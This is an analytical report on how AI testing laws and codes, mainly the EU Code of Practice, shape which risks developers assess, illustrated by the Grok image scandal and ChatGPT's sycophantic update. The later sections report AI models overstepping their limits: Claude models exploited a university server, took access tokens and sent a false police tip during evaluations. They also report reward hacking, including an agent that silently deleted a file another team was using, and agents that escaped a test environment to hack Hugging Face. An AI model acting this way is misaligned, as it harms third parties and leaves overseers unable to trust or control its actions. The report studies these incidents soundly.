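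The damage to minority groups' language came partly from bad labels, which led classifiers to treat harmless dialect as abuse. But even a perfect toxicity score wouldn't measure how well a model writes in African-American English, so a developer that cares about this has to test it separately. China's limit on refusals is also a separate test, which regulators could add in advance because refusing too much is an obvious way to pass a content test. The effect on dialects was less obvious, and researchers found it by testing models on text that the toxicity score was never meant to assess.

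## How did Europe choose the risks that must always be assessed?

The European Union published three drafts of its Code before the final version of July 2025, and they show how the list of compulsory risks changed. The final list has four specified risks, which do not include fake intimate images of real people. Less than six months later, users of Grok, a chatbot whose developer had signed the Code's safety chapter, were making such images on a huge scale. Critics had warned that developers would neglect risks left off the list, and at first sight the Grok case seems to prove them right.

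The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the safety and security chapter, which covers testing. In their opening statement to the third draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) reported 427 responses to an initial consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second.

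### From six compulsory risks to four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks for developers to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Developers could add others. The drafters had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and asked for suggestions.

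Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) warned that these categories would draw resources away from risks supported by better evidence. At the time, discrimination was still on the list.

The second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, had five compulsory risks because the drafters made automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the compulsory list. Intimate images became one example in a second list of risks that developers had to consider but might not have to assess.

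The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also explained how the drafters chose these risks. They started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, then considered how quickly a harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. They also applied three practical criteria: the risk should already be recognized in major international guidance, a model's developer should be able to assess it, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed.

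The practical criteria are sensible, since it is hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. But they favor risks that companies and researchers already study. A legal duty might prompt someone to invent a test for a neglected risk, but these criteria tend to keep such risks off the list.

In March 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The four compulsory risks that remained are the same four in the final Code.

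| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Intimate images | What developers had to do about other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory | Undecided | Nothing specific; they could add risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory | Listed for consideration | Consider the second list when looking for further risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Listed for potential consideration | Listed for potential consideration | Assess other systemic risks that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
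| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | Example to draw on | Example to draw on | Search five broad types of risk and assess any that prove systemic |

Under the March draft, a developer had to assess a risk on the second list if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics called this list "optional", which is a slight exaggeration. But the developer decided whether a risk met those conditions, and the drafters themselves referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess".

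### How the final search works

In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the instructions for finding risks are in Measure 2.1. A developer follows these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that the developer must draw on, including risks to mental health, discrimination and intimate images made without consent. The developer must also take account of incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.
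2. It analyzes each risk's nature and sources. The sources include what the model can do, its propensities (discriminatory bias is one example) and how many people use it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the first three steps turned up.

A risk can be excluded at the third step. The Code lists three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. The number of people a model reaches can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but it is not one of the essential characteristics.

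A developer whose advanced chatbot can also edit photos might put fake intimate images on its initial list of risks, as Appendix 1.1 suggests. It might then drop them, deciding that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because cheap apps built on much weaker models can already undress people in photos. The developer would have followed the steps without having to run any tests for such images. Another developer could reach the opposite conclusion, because a better model makes more convincing fakes and follows more complicated requests.

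Any risk that remains is treated much like the four specified ones, including an estimate of how likely and severe the harm is and monitoring after release. One difference is that measurable tiers are compulsory only for the specified risks. For other risks, the developer can use different criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk.

Under the Code, developers do open-ended testing as part of analyzing each risk they have already identified. A tester studying cyber offence should watch for unexpected behavior, and may happen to find something unrelated. The first draft went further by calling for substantial exploratory work to find risks that nobody had yet identified.

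Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report describing how it looked for risks within the five types. The regulator can therefore see whether the developer searched and question how it did so. The Code doesn't expressly require the developer to explain why it rejected each risk it considered, although those explanations would be the most useful record for anyone trying to find out what the list had led developers to ignore.

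### The drafters' reasons

The argument over the third draft was largely about one sentence in the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The drafters read the first part as a condition that every systemic risk must meet. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon can do something weaker models can't. But a biased model may be no more capable than its rivals, and a weaker model may be more biased.

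They also argued that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had moved. In the notes to the third draft, they called those risks serious and pointed to the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, and the EU's laws on large online platforms and digital markets. On this view, the company that builds a hiring tool should test it for bias, because that company knows how employers will use it.

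The drafters also wanted to avoid imposing an excessive burden. In a statement issued with the final Code and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, so this reading was evidently still unsettled.

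### The critics' reasons

In its reply, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out that the Act's introductory text names harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy when it describes systemic risks. A widely used model can also spread a familiar harm to millions of people through the products that other companies build on it. CDT considers the risk systemic because of that scale, whether or not the underlying capability is new.

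People who wrote the Act agreed. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators said that a risk could be systemic simply because many people use a model. Caroli had also worked on the Act, as a European Parliament staffer.

The definition's wording supports the drafters, since "specific to" applies to every systemic risk and reach appears only later, as a reason the impact is significant. But the introductory text names discrimination as an example of a systemic risk, which supports the critics, because it would be odd to then adopt a definition that usually excludes it.

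CDT also disputed the idea that bias is unrelated to capability. It cited research in which larger models were better at processing African-American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds, at least one kind of discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, and it could qualify as systemic even under the drafters' interpretation.

CDT's most practical reply is that the other laws leave gaps. The Act's stricter rules for AI systems apply only to certain uses, such as hiring, so a general chatbot may fall outside them. Where they do apply, the company building the product must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or the technical information it supplies. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model usually can't retrain that model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments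 only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

CDT therefore predicted that assessment of these risks would "fall through the cracks". It added that outside assessors would not fix this, because the draft required them to examine only the risks the developer had selected.

A group of organizations and academics, including 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a similar argument in *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They said the draft replaced a duty of "risk investigation and discovery" with letting the developer choose the risks. CDT's European office and Harris also signed this letter, so the three documents don't independently confirm one another.

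The final Code partly addressed them. Developers must now search for risks of all five types, draw on named examples and describe the search to the regulator. But the Code kept the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it did not restore discrimination or intimate images to the compulsory list.

### Did the list copy what companies already tested?

The drafters had an incentive to stay close to existing practice, because the Code works only if companies choose to sign it. The civil society letter quotes the drafters as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a framework that many companies already used. The letter's signatories feared that the drafters were under heavy pressure to trim the Code so that more companies would sign.

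OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, which roughly match the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation was less common in other companies' frameworks, so it was a new requirement for some developers.

The letter cites frameworks from nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. According to its signatories, all but one failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and many, including Google's and Meta's, left out bias and discrimination.

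The signatories meant this as a reason not to rely on companies' frameworks. The frameworks came before the Code, so the Code can't have caused these omissions. Nor does an omission prove that a company doesn't test for bias, because it can do so under a different policy. A more plausible criticism is that the Code could have made companies look for a wider range of failures but didn't. If assessing discrimination had stayed compulsory, companies that signed the Code would have had to define measurable risk tiers for it and report their results, as they now do for cyber offence.

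### Grok and the undressed images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into the social network X, which Musk also owns. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website that could produce adult images, including full nudity. During the autumn, X users increasingly replied to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the person pictured or put them in a bikini, and these requests surged in December.

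*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January. The group did not filter the images by subject. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of all the images, or 400, showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal clothing.

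The sample can't show how many of the people had agreed to the pictures, but 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to someone else's post. Users only had to ask for the pictures and didn't need any trick to get around a safeguard.

This is one of the risks critics had named. In March 2025 Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues warned that people were already using AI models to build "undressing" apps. xAI later signed the Code's safety and security chapter, and AI Forensics writes that this committed it to identify risks from such images under Appendix 1.4. But the examples AI Forensics quotes are in Appendix 1.1, so xAI could have put the risk on its initial list and then decided that it wasn't systemic.

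It is also unclear whether the chapter covered the model that made the images. CSET counts Grok 3 among the models with systemic risk. But Grok 3 came out before the Act's duties took effect, so xAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A chatbot can also pass image requests to a separate model, which might fall below the computing threshold. AI Forensics argued that Grok's reach through X should be enough to classify it as a model with systemic risk.

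#### What had xAI assessed?

No public record shows whether xAI considered this risk under the Code. A report to the AI Office would have to describe how xAI searched for risks to fundamental rights, but such reports are confidential. xAI may have listed intimate images as a possible risk and then rejected them, tested for them and released the model anyway, or never thought about them.

The Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess systemic risks, including illegal content and gender-based violence. According to AI Forensics, X acknowledged in its published assessments that generative AI was a significant source of risks involving illegal content and fundamental rights, without mentioning Grok by name.

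X had recognized the general danger of abusive images, and its safeguards included comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known ones. This can stop people from reposting known images, which is the older form of the problem, but an image that Grok has just created has no fingerprint on file.

The drafters' claim that other laws would deal with such risks was therefore only partly right. The Digital Services Act covered X and let the Commission intervene. On 8 January, the Commission extended an order requiring X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. But the act didn't cover Grok's own website and app, where users could make far more explicit images. The EU's directive on violence against women was also a poor fit, because it targets only fakes that show someone in sexual activity, and only once a person has made them available to many others.

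#### Did xAI miss the problem or tolerate it?

The company knew about the problem by early January. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the next day Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, who could still make the images. The share made by verified users rose from 22% to virtually all.

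X announced on 15 January that it had taken measures to stop Grok from creating intimate images of people. By then the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. Such a fast drop suggests that xAI could have added at least some safeguards earlier, although restricting the tool to subscribers may have changed what users asked for. On 20 January AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualized images of individuals.

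It is harder to establish what xAI knew before late December. It had deliberately built a mode for nudity, and misuse on real people's photos was an obvious risk. A few minutes of testing with ordinary requests would have revealed the problem. The company either didn't run that test or ran it and released the feature anyway. From January at the latest, xAI knew about the failure and tolerated it.

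That makes Grok weak evidence for the critics' prediction that developers would not assess risks left off the compulsory list. Nobody outside xAI and the regulators can say whether xAI assessed this risk. There is also no sign that xAI moved staff from testing for intimate images to testing for the four specified risks. Comparing xAI's safeguards with those of Google and OpenAI would be more informative, because both also signed the Code and offer image generators. If Google and OpenAI had blocked requests for intimate images all along, the shared list couldn't explain why xAI hadn't.

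A compulsory assessment might still have helped. xAI would have had to test for intimate images, set a limit and explain to the AI Office why the result was acceptable. The test would have left a dated record of what the company knew, though it would hardly have found anything surprising. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on these models until August 2026, seven months after the scandal.

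### The EU bans undressing tools

The EU then banned nudification apps themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

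The new text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

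The ban applies whether or not the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so it covers small undressing apps as well as Grok. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that a company can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. This also gives developers of general-purpose systems a reason to test, because they can hardly know whether their safeguards are adequate without trying to get past them.

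Enforcement has started slowly. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

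The wording may also not cover much of what happened on X. Many of the images that AI Forensics counted showed women in bikinis or similar clothing, which doesn't necessarily expose intimate parts or depict a sexual act. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to explicit content don't cover such pictures, or fakes that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A developer that tests only for what the ban covers could still let users make fake pictures of strangers in bikinis.

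## What did developers miss while testing for dangerous capabilities?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and sometimes endorse their delusions. Sycophancy wasn't on the company's formal list of severe risks to test for before a release. No law yet required OpenAI to test for sycophancy or the listed risks, since the EU's duties began that August and California's the following January. The case therefore shows how a company's own list, rather than a legal mandate, can shape a release.

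### How the flattering update got through

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. Its review process for updates had several parts:

- automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of personality and general usefulness;
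- hands-on testing by experienced staff, informally called "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health;
- for the most advanced models, tests for severe risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, along with red-teaming;
- a trial that compared how a small number of users rated and used the new version.

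The safety tests were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result would stop the release. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, when a model makes things up, but it used those results mostly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model's behavior discouraged it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists free sycophancy test sets, including one from Anthropic, so a lack of ready-made tests doesn't explain the omission.

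The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The preference for agreeable answers probably distorted the user trial too, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly.

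OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users meanwhile reported that ChatGPT had praised absurd business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

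Users didn't have to get around any safeguard, and the same was true of the undressed images that Grok made eight months later. A test designed to catch malicious users would probably have missed a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones.

OpenAI had never made sycophancy part of its release tests, and its account gives no sign that the company cut sycophancy testing to make room for tests of dangerous capabilities. The formal list seems to have mattered by determining which results could stop a release and which were only advisory. The testers were uneasy, but no rule gave their unease more weight than good metrics.

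Georgetown Law also describes two changes from earlier that month. The Financial Times reported on 10 April that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Such a cut would make displacement more likely. On 15 April OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before release. The second change has limited relevance, because a test of whether a model can manipulate the public wouldn't necessarily reveal that it agrees too readily with an individual user.

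After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders still had no way to check whether OpenAI had made these changes.

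### Harm that builds up over long conversations

OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but in May 2025 this work was not yet part of the release process either. The company said it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that such use hadn't been a primary focus.

Georgetown Law summarizes several cases from a New York Times investigation. ChatGPT told one man to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. Another man, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became romantically attached to the chatbot and died after charging at police officers with a knife. These cases concern ChatGPT in general, and an update that lasted only a few days can't account for all of them.

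OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but a model can respond well to a single question and still respond badly to someone who has been confiding in it for weeks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that some harms, such as emotional dependence, build up over months and that fixed tests of a model's content before release can't detect them, even in principle. It also argues that a company's own testers tend to miss such harms because most are adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person would react.

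"In principle" is probably too strong, since a developer can simulate a long conversation and check whether the model's answers get worse. But a simulation can't show whether a real person would stop seeing friends, so the developer would still need to follow what happens after release.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and that October it announced that it would add other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to the tests for future models. The announcement came six months after the sycophantic update and after a family had sued the company over a teenager's suicide, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI was responding to its own research and how much to outside pressure.

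The danger was already known. Williams and Scurrell describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after another company's AI companion encouraged dependence and ignored signs of suicidal thinking. The case became public that October, about six months before OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### What Claude did on real websites

Tests for dangerous capabilities can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet.

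Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The scan had missed some transcripts. The company found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported that the search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

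By then another Claude model had sent a false murder tip to the police, and Anthropic didn't yet know. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out during an evaluation. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

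Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had followed it up. The police department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

The evaluation's instructions are part of the explanation. They told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had thought of several ways a model could cause trouble on a live website but missed this one.

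Anthropic was also monitoring for other kinds of failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated checks for models that escaped from a sealed test environment, and for mistakes in how staff had set up that environment. In the police case, Claude was supposed to have web access, so there was no sealed environment to escape from. The search of 481 million transcripts was much broader, but Anthropic compared what it found with break-ins to real systems. A tip that went to a spam folder would hardly have seemed as severe, even if the search had covered it.

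Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behavior: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude couldn't reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it used a flaw in a script on the university's server to take control of some functions there. In another, it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.

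Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In the case of the tip, however, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The company judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report, though this is a weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

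California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when Claude sent the tip, but a false tip is much less serious than the deaths or billion-dollar losses the law covers. Nothing suggests the law drew Anthropic's staff away from checking web forms. The company was searching hard for unintended behavior, and it looked for behavior similar to the incidents it already knew about.

### Cheating, which no law names

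Some models also engage in what researchers call reward hacking, finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system or the literal instructions without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

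In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the results of a cheating test on 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the results for several of the models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
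|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

None of the laws and codes described earlier requires a test for cheating on ordinary tasks. A developer following the EU's Code could reasonably include one when assessing loss of control, which is how Gray Swan classifies the test, but the Code leaves that choice to the developer.

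Google's results make it hard to attribute the wide range simply to some companies neglecting a property because no law names it. Google made both the model with the highest rate and one with a rate about one eighth as high, and it was subject to the same laws throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic also reached low rates without a mandate. The rates measure how models behave, not how much their developers tested them, so a high rate could mean that the developer never tested for the property, or that it did and released the model anyway.

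The measured rate of cheating also depends on how cheating is defined. Gray Swan counts a model as cheating if it reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another AI model to read each run, and treats the resulting counts as minimum estimates because that model can miss cases.

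Agents that cheat on a test can affect systems outside it. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents cheated by using the dangerous capability that OpenAI was testing.

### What developers publish about bias and other social effects

These incidents show gaps at particular companies. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider trend by examining what developers published when they released 186 models. They scored each release on each of seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, environmental impact and privacy. A release got 0 on a subject if the developer reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and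 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

They give average scores for each quarter. Combining these by year, and giving every model equal weight, produces the following averages.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
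| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Between 2022 and 2025, reporting on bias fell by about two fifths and reporting on environmental impact fell by almost nine tenths. Reporting on sensitive content held up better, while reporting on privacy was close to zero throughout.

Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. A change in the mix of companies releasing models would not explain these declines. Meta reported its bias evaluations well for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

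Dangerous-capability testing became more formal over the same years, starting with Anthropic's policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's that December. The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that this testing displaced attention to environmental costs. Reuel and colleagues date the significant fall to after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.75 at the start of 2023, before either policy existed.

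The bias score fits this explanation better at first. It dropped from 0.87 to 0.23 in the middle of 2024, when these policies were in place but no frontier law was. But it rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, even though developers were still testing for dangerous capabilities. The EU's duties took effect during that quarter and may have caused the rise, but the quarter included only 11 models, so a few careful developers could also have produced it.

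The researchers also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate had led the company to downplay it. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. A company could publish less for these reasons and still run the tests. But other interviewees mentioned scarce research staff and the time it takes to design new evaluations, and under those conditions one kind of testing could displace another.

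Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed to concerns about reputation. Companies worry that a toxic answer will embarrass them, and their risk management already covers toxicity. Testing for a property can therefore become standard without a legal mandate if failing the test would make headlines.

In a sample of 16 developers that Reuel and colleagues highlight, the companies that took dangerous capabilities most seriously reported more on bias. The civil society letter on the EU's Code cited the frameworks for severe risks of five of the 16 (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Their average scores for bias ranged from 1.22 to 2.0, while none of the other 11 scored above 1.0. If tests for dangerous capabilities used up effort that would otherwise go to bias, these five might be expected to report less on bias than the others.

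Those five are mostly large companies that can afford more testing of every kind, and the averages include models they released before they had such frameworks. The comparison suggests that money and staff explain more of the difference between developers than any trade-off between testing for bias and testing for dangerous capabilities, though testing for dangerous capabilities could still displace bias testing inside a company.

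Reuel and colleagues left tests for risks such as bioweapons out of their data, so the data can't show whether a company reported less on bias as it tested more for weapons risks. Even with those tests included, the data would show only what the company published. One interviewee said a company often runs evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us."

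## When does a mandate make developers look somewhere new?

A testing law can also make developers look for failures they had been ignoring, but only where their own testing has gaps. The public benchmarks they used before Europe's duties began had large gaps.

### What the usual benchmarks covered

In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias, from the EU's Code. Leading developers had reported using five of the benchmarks. The sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts.

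Human experts first labeled 597 of the questions. Three AI models then labeled the same questions, and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Category | Questions | Average share of each benchmark |
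|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

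A question can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The large numbers are less reliable than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A single benchmark, BBQ, contributes about 15 of the 17.2 percentage points for bias. Without it, bias would have looked almost as neglected as manipulation. Gemini also classified 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam.

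Generous labeling overstates coverage, so the zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks. But developers may still have tested for these things in other ways. Prandi and colleagues left out purpose-built tests of dangerous capabilities, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. They acknowledge that organizations such as METR run specialized and often confidential evaluations, but argue that these aren't part of the standardized public evidence.

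They also write that hallucination, bias and unreliability crowd out the evaluation of other risks. Counting questions can't show that, because a developer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions with little effort, while a realistic test of whether a model evades oversight may take months to build. The count does show that the most widely used tests were narrow before any frontier law was in force.

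Some developers did much more than run these benchmarks. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Such passages don't prove that a company's tests are good, but they suggest that much of the Code covered things several leading companies already said they did. A legal minimum changes little for those companies, but it can matter a lot for one that never had the practice or has just given it up, as OpenAI had with persuasion.

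### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk on 15 April 2025. A month earlier, the Code's third draft had included harmful manipulation among the risks developers would have to assess, so the prospect of a legal duty wasn't enough to keep persuasion on the company's list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the decision. The company tracks a capability only if it can be measured and could plausibly cause severe harm that is new and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and also left it off a second list of capabilities that needed more research. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor for violations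 after release.

Manipulation then reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It lists the same four risks as the Code. The legal cause is unusually clear because OpenAI's own framework didn't change to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

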